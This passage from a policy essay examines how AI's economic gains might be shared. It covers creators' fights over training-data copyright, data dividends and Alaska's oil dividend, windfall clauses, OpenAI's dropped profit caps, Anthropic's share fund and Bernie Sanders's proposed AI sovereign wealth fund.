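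Access to ministers is easier to trace. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) is a briefing for a meeting that Albanese and other Australian ministers held with Anthropic's chief executive on 1 April 2026. Three months later, songwriters and artists went to Parliament House to speak to Tony Burke, the arts minister. The Lawyer Mag's report describes a divided cabinet, with Burke and Rowland more protective of creators and the industry minister more interested in the investment. Both sides therefore had allies in the government, which may partly explain why it changed direction so often.

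### Why the laws differ

Having large AI companies at home might make a government favour free training. This fits the United States quite well, but Australia has no comparable developer, and its ministers were still tempted because they hoped to attract data centres. The hope of investment therefore explains more than the presence of local firms, although the threat to withhold it may be weaker than it sounds. Anthropic signed its first data-centre deal in Australia in September 2026, while the law was unchanged. Information Age expects the company to use the site to run Claude, not to train it, so a country that insists on permission may lose the training but still get some of the investment.

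Well-organised creative industries help explain why the British and Australian exceptions failed. The letter to Albanese had signatories from Argentina, Hungary, Poland and many other countries, so a government that proposes an exception now faces opponents abroad as well as at home. Of the 62 organisations, only about ten mainly represent individual creators. Most of the others represent publishers, labels and other owners, who gain most from keeping the right to refuse. That may be why the campaign was much firmer about consent than about how to pay people whom no AI company would ever approach. Organisation does not explain everything, though, since the United States has the largest entertainment industry in the world and has not passed a law for it.

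Trade pressure mostly supports leaving the law alone. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that the Australian proposals would violate the country's free-trade agreement with the United States, and that a fund only for Australians would break the rule of national treatment, under which a country must treat foreign owners as well as its own. If Australia had to pay American labels and studios from the fund, much of the money would leave the country and the plan would appeal less to voters. The coalition also says that India's statutory licence, which would have made American companies pay for training, stalled after overwhelming opposition from the US government, creators and the technology industry. The US government also wants its companies to train freely at home.

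Courts give legislators a reason to wait, particularly in the United States, where judges were already applying fair use. That reason explains less about Australia, which had no major ruling on AI training and still did not legislate. The Australian law firm Shine Lawyers did not begin looking into a class action until 20 November 2026.

The law a country had when ChatGPT appeared is a better guide than any of these. In all five jurisdictions in the table, and in Japan and India, the statutory rule on whether a company may copy works for training is essentially unchanged since November 2022. AI companies and rightsholders are both strong enough to block a change that hurts them, so whichever side the old law favoured has kept its advantage. Seven cases are too few to prove this, and four years is not long for copyright law. West Germany passed its levy in 1965, well over a decade after home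 tape recorders went on sale.

### Blocking a rule and winning a payment

A block here means that a government proposed or officially considered a rule that creators' groups opposed, then dropped the rule. A payment means a law that obliges AI companies to pay for training.

| Outcome | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Creators' groups blocked a rule | Australia's exception (2025), Spain's extended licence (2025), Britain's exception (2026) | 3 |
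| Legislators passed an exception | Japan (2018), EU (2019), Singapore (2021) | 3 |
| Legislators passed a disclosure rule | EU, California | 2 |
| Legislators passed a payment | None | 0 |
| Undecided | Australia's new options, EU review, India's licence, US bills | 4 |

The Digital Creators Coalition would also count Chile, Colombia and Hong Kong as places where exceptions were blocked, bringing the total to six. That is probably the upper end, because the coalition has an interest in making Australia look isolated and governments drop proposals for many reasons. The exceptions that passed all date from before ChatGPT, while creators' successes in blocking them all came later. Creators became good at stopping exceptions once they could see what the models did with their work.

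Spain's case is hard to group with the others because creators there blocked a rule that would have paid them. India's might become similar if its plan never recovers. Some creators would rather go unpaid than lose the right to refuse, which is a coherent position. But it also suits AI companies that can train elsewhere, because nobody has to pay.

Blocking an exception can still help creators later. If Australia had passed the exception in 2025, Anthropic would have had no reason to ask about its liability to small owners, and creators would have had nothing to bargain with. Of the countries compared here, Australia is probably the most likely to require payment by law, because unlicensed training there is illegal, owners can do little to enforce that against companies that train abroad, and some of those companies want the law clarified. West Germany was in a similar position when it adopted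 its levy on home recording.

Creators in Britain and Australia have been able to win by persuading governments to do nothing, because copyright there already required permission. Few other workers could use this strategy. Call-centre staff whose recorded calls train an AI, for example, usually have no such protection, so inaction would not help them.

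## Could everyone be paid a dividend for their data?

Call-centre staff do not own the recordings of their calls, and most people who have reviewed products or answered questions on forums have no collecting society to gather royalties for them. A data dividend would pay people like these for the use of their data. In PBS NewsHour's *Should government pay for the information it collects*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier traces the idea to Ted Nelson, who began designing digital networks around 1960 and wanted them to send a tiny payment to everyone who contributed something.

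Lanier revived the idea in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, which Nieman Lab's *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments* (2013) describes. He blamed the web's one-way links, which keep people from seeing who is making money from their information. In *Why Government Should Be Paying You for Your Information*, Lanier (2013) wanted two-way links that would show where the value was going. Such links would not help much with a language model, whose answers are hard to trace to particular texts.

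### Data as labour

Five years later Lanier and four economists turned this into an economic argument in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). They argue that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online activity that the companies collect and own, when it should be treated as work that users do and earn money from. The distinction matters most if AI takes many people's jobs. If data is capital, displaced workers may need a basic income from the state, but if data is labour, some of them could earn a living by producing it.

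Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues also thought that not paying for data held AI back. Companies had plenty of data on what people watched and bought, but much less on how they did their jobs, because workers and employers seldom gave that away. The researchers blamed the lack of payment partly on monopsony, in which a few large buyers can keep the price low. Their remedies included a data union. One user has no bargaining power against Facebook, but if members reached the site through their union, the union could cut off Facebook's access to all of them at once.

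Part of this has come true, since AI companies now pay doctors and programmers to produce data about their work. But ordinary users still get nothing, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe data unions as still experimenting with collective bargaining. If users went on strike, they could withhold only new data. An ordinary trade union has done better at *Le Monde*, which agreed to share licensing income with its journalists. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute the agreement to union pressure.

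### What became of California's data dividend

On 12 February 2019 California's new governor, Gavin Newsom, said he had asked his team to develop a data dividend. Mehrotra (2019), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Google, Facebook to Share Profits*, described the proposal as a call for technology companies to share their profits with consumers. Newsom did not explain who would pay, how much, or for what. The law firm Akin Gump, in *California's Governor Signals Potential Threat to Businesses' Use of Consumer Data* (2019), warned companies to expect legislation. That June Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in Congress to make large platforms tell users what their data was worth, but it never passed.

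Nothing came of Newsom's idea either, according to *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). State senator Steve Glazer later proposed a "data extract fee" on platforms that earned more than $2.5 billion a year from advertising to Californians. It would have raised about $1 billion a year, with half going to tax credits towards reporters' salaries, 40% to schools and no payments to residents. Newsom regarded the fee as a tax and would not sign it. In August 2024 he and Google agreed instead on a five-year programme, mostly for journalism, with about $173 million from Google and $70 million from the state. That is about $49 million a year, or $1.25 for each Californian.

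On the precedent reading, what creators win should later spread to everyone. In California, the claim on behalf of everyone came first and failed, and an organised industry then got a small payment. This fits the same-forces reading better, though California is only one state.

### Paying for each person's data, or paying everyone

A data dividend can mean two different things. The first design pays people for their own data, with more going to those whose data is more valuable. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax 2019) offers methods for dividing advertising profits this way. The second design pays everyone the same amount, because the data came from everyone and its value depends on having all of it together. Newsom mixed the two in his speech. He said that each person's data "has value and it belongs to you", which suggests the first design, but a dividend for all Californians sounds more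 like the second.

Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated the first design on ten public datasets. They scored each piece of data with influence functions and converted the scores into shares of a fund. Data that made the model worse got negative scores, which they handled in different ways. They measured inequality in the payments with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and 100 if one person gets everything. When they raised all the scores until the lowest was zero, people who had each supplied one item got nearly equal payments. When they ignored negative scores, or paid for the size of an effect whether it was good or bad, the index sometimes reached about 80, compared with 39.1 for American incomes. In one dataset, paying for the size of the effect gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman.

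Two rules that both pay people by contribution can give very different results. The estimates were least accurate for neural networks. For product reviews, even paying a fixed amount per review gave people very unequal totals, because a few people write most of the reviews.

### What each person would get

At its latest pace, OpenAI takes in $40 billion a year. Suppose 5% of this, the highest rate in the earlier levy example, goes into a data dividend of $2 billion a year. Suppose also that OpenAI has a billion users and the most active tenth write 60% of the messages.

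| Who shares the $2 billion | How they share it | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| All billion users | Equally | $2.00 |
| The most active 100 million users | By messages written | $12.00 |
| The other 900 million users | By messages written | $0.89 |
| All 340 million Americans | Equally | $5.88 |

Paying people according to how much they use AI gives the most to someone who works with a chatbot all day and nothing to a cleaner who never opens one. It also gives nothing to a translator who lost her job to AI and does not use it, even if the model learned from her translations.

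An equal payment to all Americans would reach both the cleaner and the translator. The payment is larger in the table only because Americans get 5% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue, which other countries would be unlikely to accept. If the 5% came only from American customers' revenue, and that were 40% of the total, each American would get $2.35.

Advocates have used much larger figures. In a *New York Times* column, Porter (2018) assumed that AI accounted for 10% of the economy and that the companies paid two thirds of their income for data, roughly labour's share of income in the whole economy. On those assumptions, the median household of four would gain $20,000 a year. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined worldwide revenue of $108 billion a year equals only about 0.3% of American output, and paying out all of it would give each American only about $318. Porter's figure gives an idea of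 what could be at stake with transformative AI, but it could be reached only if AI became far bigger and somebody made the companies pay.

### Alaska's dividend from oil

Supporters of equal payments often cite the yearly dividend that Alaska has paid nearly all its residents since 1982. Hillary Clinton considered a national version during her 2016 presidential campaign. In the 1970s, oil from Alaska's North Slope brought the state nearly $900 million, which legislators quickly spent. Voters then created the Alaska Permanent Fund to save and invest part of the oil royalties. The fund began with $734,000 and is now worth $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

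Alaska residents qualify for the state's dividend after a year there, and children get the same amount as adults. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* lists dividends ranging from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022. Someone who collected every dividend from 1982 to 2024 would have received about $52,800. The 2026 payment is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

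Critics of these payments often worry that people will stop working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before 1982. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Based on studies of lottery winners, employment would have been expected to fall by 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think that people spending the dividend created enough jobs to offset most or all of that fall. Some of the new part-timers may have cut their hours, while others may have had no job before. These results are weak evidence about a dividend that people could live on, since the average family received only about $3,900 a year.

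The effect on poverty was larger. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, estimates that the dividend reduced the number of Alaskans below the poverty line by 20% to 40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, the poverty rate fell from 28% to less than 22%. Inequality hardly changed, because the rich receive the dividend too. The effect on poverty has weakened since 2000 as inflation has eroded the payments.

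Alaska's dividend is popular. In a 2017 survey cited by Jones and Marinescu, 40% of Alaskans said it had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years, and 20% said it had made none. Even so, the state has cut it. For decades the state calculated the dividend from the fund's average earnings over five years. In 2016, with oil revenue down, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's value each year to pay for both dividends and public services.

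In 2025 Alaska's governor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed a dividend of about $3,900 per person, which would have drained more than half of the state's main reserve. *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Stone, 2025) reports that legislators chose $1,000 instead, the smallest dividend ever after inflation. In 2026 the state is paying about $720 million to nearly 600,000 people. That is less than a fifth of the $4 billion that left the fund's earnings account for the budget and the dividend, according to *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (Alaska News, 2026). Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, objects that cutting the dividend to fund the government hurts middle- and lower-income families. Alaska has no state income tax, so cutting the dividend by $1,000 takes as much from a low-income fisherman as from a surgeon.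 Alaskans also have no legal protection like the EU rule that helped Spain's creators get their copying levy back.

### Where data differs from oil

The state owned the land under Alaska's biggest oil field, so companies had to lease it and pay royalties. No government owns the text of the web. Oil companies also had to drill in Alaska to get that oil, whereas an AI developer can train in whichever country lets it copy for free. A government can still charge AI developers for sales to its own citizens, as Open Future proposes, but that uses its power to tax, and it could charge the same amount without citing data as the reason.

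Oil has a world price, so Alaska could tell roughly what each barrel was worth. Data has no such price, partly because any number of companies can use the same text. Voters also had a reason to save the oil money because oil, unlike data, runs out. Payments for data could still stop, though, if developers needed less of it.

Alaska's dividend no longer depends much on oil. In 1982 the year's oil revenue equalled 12.2% of the fund's value, but by 2016 it had fallen to 0.6% because the investments had grown so much. A data dividend modelled on Alaska's would therefore come mostly from investments, perhaps in AI companies. To match Alaska's fund, which is worth about $124,000 per resident, a national fund would need $42 trillion, more than the US produces in a year.

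### Privacy and small payments

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, welcomed Newsom's speech but hoped he did not mean payments for personal information. It argued that privacy is a human right, and that selling it would divide people by income into privacy "haves" and "have-nots". Companies, it said, would pay people a few dollars and keep collecting their data as before.

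Lanier had addressed this objection six years earlier, arguing that privacy laws cannot keep up with programmers, so making companies pay for information would restrain them better than rules. This might work if the price were high. At $2 per user a year, EFF's objection is stronger, because companies would have little reason to collect less.

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues respond to the complaint that payments would be small by arguing that data may keep its value longer than critics expect. A model may need a great deal of data before it can attempt a difficult task, so the returns to additional data may fall only gradually. If they are right, the total available for payment could be large, but this does not help a person who bargains alone.

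The Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* argues that groups should bargain over data. It acknowledges a drawback: charging for data requires excluding some people, while projects like Wikipedia depend on being open to everyone. It suggests that communities should be able to choose to stay open.

An equal dividend avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to give up privacy to receive it, and Wikipedia can stay free. But if the company pays a percentage of its revenue, collecting less data does not reduce its bill, so the dividend would not restrain surveillance the way Lanier hoped.

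## Would AI companies bind themselves to share very large profits?

Unlike a data dividend, which needs a government that will make companies pay, a windfall clause needs only a company willing to promise part of its future profits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, and researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI worked out the details. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues designed it for an unlikely future in which a few AI companies earn more than any company ever has, perhaps while many people lose their jobs.

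### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues compare a company's profit before tax with the output of the whole world economy, so the thresholds rise as the economy grows. They treat 1% of world output as the point where profits become a windfall. Their illustrative scale works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these thresholds:

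| Profit as a share of world output | Profit at today's output | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $600 billion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $480 billion, which is $4.8 billion, or 0.8% of its profit. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe 1% of the part between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, which is $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion, which is $240 billion. The total of $250.8 billion is about 10% of its profit, or about $30 for each person alive.

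Below $1.2 trillion the clause costs a company very little, since a typical large American company already gives about 1% of its profit to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues included the 1% bracket to let the company and the recipients get used to the payments while they were small. A company that had paid for several years would find it harder to argue that it never meant to be bound.

In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned enough to reach the 1% bracket. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since reached it, earning about $132 billion after tax in 2025. If it had signed, it would owe 1% of the $12 billion above the threshold, or $120 million, and more if profit were measured before tax. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, would probably owe something too. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, since even their combined revenue falls short of the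 first threshold. No company's profit is close to $1.2 trillion.

The payment also depends on how many companies share the gains. Four rivals earning $600 billion each would together owe $19.2 billion, less than a tenth of what a single company earning $2.4 trillion would owe. If competition pushed AI prices down, the companies would owe even less under the clause, and office workers who had lost their jobs to cheap AI might get nothing from it.

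### Why a company would have to sign early

A windfall clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, a separate body that receives and spends the money. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors: a panel of experts who make grants wherever they do the most good, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams that apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. All three could help people in countries that have no AI companies to tax.

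Directors of an ordinary American company must act in its interests, so shareholders could challenge a promise to give away a tenth of its profit. Courts would judge the promise by what the directors could expect when they made it. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted Mark Zuckerberg share options that eventually brought him over $5.3 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues think the options were reasonable pay in 2005, and that a windfall clause would be just as reasonable while a windfall is improbable. Shareholders would have about three years from the signing to challenge the clause, so they would probably be too late by the time it cost them anything. No court has tested this argument.

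To estimate the cost, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. With those profits it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount the payments by 10% a year and multiply by the 1% chance, which makes the whole stream worth $649 million in 2019. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away about two thirds as much in that year alone.

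A company that signed would benefit straight away. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to attract staff more easily, and cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. They also expect governments to be less inclined to seize the company or tax it heavily.

The cost rises steeply as the windfall gets nearer. With a 10% chance of the same profits starting ten years after the signing, the calculated cost is about $170 billion, roughly 260 times as much. Directors who expect a windfall therefore have the most reason not to sign, and would have the weakest legal defence if they signed. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon.

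The law has since become less of an obstacle for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most likely signers. Both are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Those directors could defend an expensive promise more easily than an ordinary company's directors could, so the main obstacle for these two companies is now the cost of the promise.

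### Ways out of the promise

A company might try to move its profits to a subsidiary or a sibling company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever earned. Selling the AI business to an outsider would not help shareholders avoid sharing either, because the sale price would count as profit.

A break-up is harder to guard against. Suppose the company with a profit of $2.4 trillion split into four companies, each earning $600 billion, and gave its shareholders shares in all of them. The total owed would fall from $250.8 billion to $19.2 billion, unless the contract bound every successor and added their profits together.

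A company can also keep its profit low by spending. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company that kept investing on this scale could become very valuable without ever reporting a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest tying the promise to the company's stock-market value instead, which managers cannot easily push down without upsetting shareholders. But the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

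The company could also try to change the promise later. It could not rewrite a contract alone, as it could a policy on its website, but it could press the distributor to accept easier terms, especially if it had chosen the distributor's leaders. Any company that owed a lot under the clause would be among the richest in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might outspend its opponents in court or bribe officials. They suggest requiring the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in the lawsuit.

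Competitors who do not sign pose a more serious problem, because investors may prefer a company that can keep all its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues would let the signer pay the distributor in non-voting shares instead of cash. The signer could then still raise money by selling new shares that receive profits before the distributor's do. This protects the company at the public's expense, because the distributor's shares are worth less if later investors are paid first. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if no design avoids such perverse incentives.

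Finally, somebody must be able to sue the company. The distributor could, since it would be a party to the contract. The people the distributor is meant to help usually could not, because American law mostly relies on state attorneys general to supervise charities, and they have little to gain from suing. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving a third party the right to sue if the distributor's managers misuse the money. That does not help if the company owns the distributor, because the distributor will not sue its owner.

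### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI came closer to a windfall clause than any other AI company, but it later gave up the profit cap that made its structure similar. It began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors, and capped what they could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so an investment of $10 million could return up to $1 billion. All profits beyond the caps would go to the non-profit, which also controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues mention this design as a possible variant of their own clause, which has a top rate of 50%.

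In 2023 *The Economist* reported that OpenAI had arranged for the caps to rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to turn a hundredfold cap into a sixhundredfold one within ten years. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would lose control. Part of a $40 billion funding round announced in March 2025 depended on the change. Former employees and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would keep control, but it still dropped the caps.

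The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The foundation also received the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The total of the old caps is not public, but suppose they let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion OpenAI paid out and gave the non-profit everything after that.

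| Total that OpenAI ever pays out | Non-profit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the restructuring leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI becomes very successful by the standards of existing companies, and much worse off if it earns the profits that a windfall clause is meant to cover. The right to further shares would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

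The caps were part of OpenAI's legal structure, but the company replaced them once investors wanted to put in far more money. This is a reason not to rely on a company alone to keep such a promise. The non-profit still received something, though, and the two attorneys general, who could have gone to court, probably improved its terms.

### Anthropic and its founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that about half the company's employees also take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity.

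On 18 October 2026, a month before its stock-market listing, Anthropic added a fund of its own. The fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic expects the fund and the earlier pledges together to put about 20% of its shares toward the public good.

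Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the 5% worth about $50 billion. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' scale, the company would currently owe nothing. Because the fund holds shares, it also gains when Anthropic grows without reporting a profit, so spending that reduces profits is much less of a problem.

The promise of more shares is vaguer. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable as the baseline, the fund could hold 15% or 41% of the company, depending on whether each 50% rise is measured from the previous step or from the baseline. The board could also decide to add nothing, leaving the fund with 5%.

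The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, a structure that Anthropic says lets it switch between forms of giving. In effect, Anthropic will own its own shares until the fund sells them or gives them away. An American private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year, but a company like this has no such duty. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would get the money. But Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It also suggested that it might make payments to "specific populations", and gave AI's effects on workers as an example of the problems it could address.

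Because nobody outside Anthropic has a clear right to enforce the plan, it matters who controls the company. According to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for Anthropic's listing, a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors, so it has some influence over whether the fund grows. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of an earlier version of the prospectus, the blogger Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

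There is at least one encouraging precedent. Before it went public in 2004, Google announced that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to charity, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through in 2005. Going public is a good time to make such a promise, since investors then buy their shares knowing about it. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, made this point about Anthropic's fund in ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026).

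### Binding, revocable or only announced

| Commitment | Status | Who could enforce it or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake, about 26% in October 2025 | Binding | The foundation owns the shares, and two attorneys general can intervene |
| Any shares that Anthropic's employees have already given to charities | Binding | The charities own them |
| OpenAI's profit caps | Revocable | OpenAI replaced them in 2025 |
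| Anthropic's fund, first 5% | Revocable, and subject to stockholders' approval when announced | Anthropic owns the fund |
| Anthropic's fund, further 2% steps | Announced | The board decides each time |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their wealth | Announced | The founders, who have published no contract |

The binding commitments have all transferred ownership to someone else, but the new owner may not be very independent of the company. When OpenAI restructured, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so to challenge the company they would have had to oppose a decision they had helped make.

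No AI company is known to have signed a contract like the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, with a fixed formula and an outside body that could sue. By 2026 companies were promising large sums but keeping control of the terms. The Associated Press found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had settled how its plans would work, how transparent they would be, or who would choose the beneficiaries. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's fund but said he would wait for evidence of what it did.

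### The same companies and the people whose works they used

Anthropic paid to settle with authors over its training data only when it faced a trial, and OpenAI has mostly paid owners of large archives. Neither company offered a share of its revenue to the millions of people whose works were on the open web.

Anthropic's planned voluntary fund, at about $50 billion, would still be some 33 times as large as its settlement with authors. But the authors have a court order, a list of works and payment dates. A translator who loses her job to Claude would get money from the fund only if Anthropic decided to help people like her, and she could not appeal if it did not. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that sharing AI profits would acknowledge the human labour and creativity behind the technology. But if the people who did that work have no say in how the profits are shared, the sharing is hard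 to distinguish from ordinary charity.

Fear of government action could explain the generosity. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies are interested in sharing partly as insurance against regulation and competition. OpenAI's interest extends to talks about giving the US government shares. O'Keefe and colleagues list lower political risk among the reasons to sign a windfall clause. They also describe Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from selling uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

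If companies share profits mainly because they fear taxes or public ownership, voluntary sharing depends on outside pressure, much as licence fees do. This fits the view that the same forces shape both. Companies would share most while governments were seriously considering such measures, and would lose interest once the danger had passed. OpenAI's removal of its caps on investors' profits also fits this account, since investors at that point had more to offer the company than the non-profit did.

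The companies' conduct over training data is weaker evidence about their motives. Anthropic argued that it owed nothing for training, and a judge agreed, so its refusal to pay may only mean that it thought the authors' claim was wrong. People can resist a claim they think is mistaken and still give generously to causes they choose. The founders held most of their wealth in shares with no public market until November 2026, so it is too early to say whether they have kept their 80% pledge. No AI company has yet earned a windfall, so nobody knows whether one would keep a promise that cost it hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

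Anthropic said in October that it would publish more about the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. If an independent body receives the shares and can sue for any that are missing, the fund will be closer to a windfall clause than anything an AI company has agreed to so far. If Anthropic keeps ownership of the shares and chooses the recipients itself, it can change its mind as OpenAI did, and fewer people would be able to object.

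## Could the public take a share through ownership or taxes?

Unlike Anthropic's fund, a tax is compulsory. On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies give half of their shares to the American public. He justifies it partly by the unpaid use of people's works as training data, so the bill links the creators' dispute to the wider division of AI's gains more directly than any other proposal.

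### How the Sanders bill would work

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would create a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares instead of cash. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a billion shares, each worth $1,000. It would issue another billion shares and give them to a public wealth fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company and be worth about $500.

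The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI, including developers whose models took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train and companies that run AI data centres, make AI chips or build advanced robots. The bill has no partial rate, so a robot maker with sales of $199 million would owe nothing, and one with sales of $201 million would owe half its shares. Companies with the same owners count as one, so they can't avoid the tax by splitting up. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of companies covered among the bill's practical problems.

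A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the fund would take shares only in the AI part. This would be very hard for Google, which uses the same models in its chatbot and its search engine. Companies would also owe the fund a new share for every share they issued later, including shares given to employees as pay.

A seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with no more than four from one party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and publish how they voted. The commission would also choose directors for each company's board, who could legally put these goals ahead of profit. With exactly half the votes, the commission could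 block most decisions but would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

### Where the $1,000 comes from

Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million Americans. If OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth $1 trillion, a half stake in each would total about $1 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion must come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other firms.

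| Public stake | Value of the fund | Payout at 5% | Per American per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every company Sanders counts | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| The same, if share prices fall by 30% | $4.9 trillion | $245 billion | $721 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic only | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 |
| 5% of every company Sanders counts | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
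| 5% of OpenAI only | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 |

Share prices could well fall, since investors' stakes would be halved and the companies' new directors would not have to aim for profit. Sanders's office points out that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, because the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But such losses would also shrink the payments.

The fund would also have to get cash from its shares. Half of every dividend would go to the other shareholders, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than five times what Alphabet earned in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money. The fund could sell shares instead, though the bill's payout rules do not require it to. Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who believe Sanders put their proposal for an equity tax into practice,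 write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that they expect the fund could regularly sell some shares without losing influence. But if it sold 5% of its shares each year, it would have less than half of them left after 14 years.

Americans would have no guaranteed right to the money either. Congress would have to approve each year's payout and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of cheques. Alaska's legislators have cut their state's dividend several times when they wanted the money for other things.

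### What does the collective-knowledge argument justify?

In the *New York Times* article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wrote that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity". He compared this knowledge to the oil that finances Norway's and Alaska's public funds, and argued that the public should share in the wealth a public resource creates. He also wrote that AI companies had "essentially stolen" the work of millions of people, from musicians to teachers.

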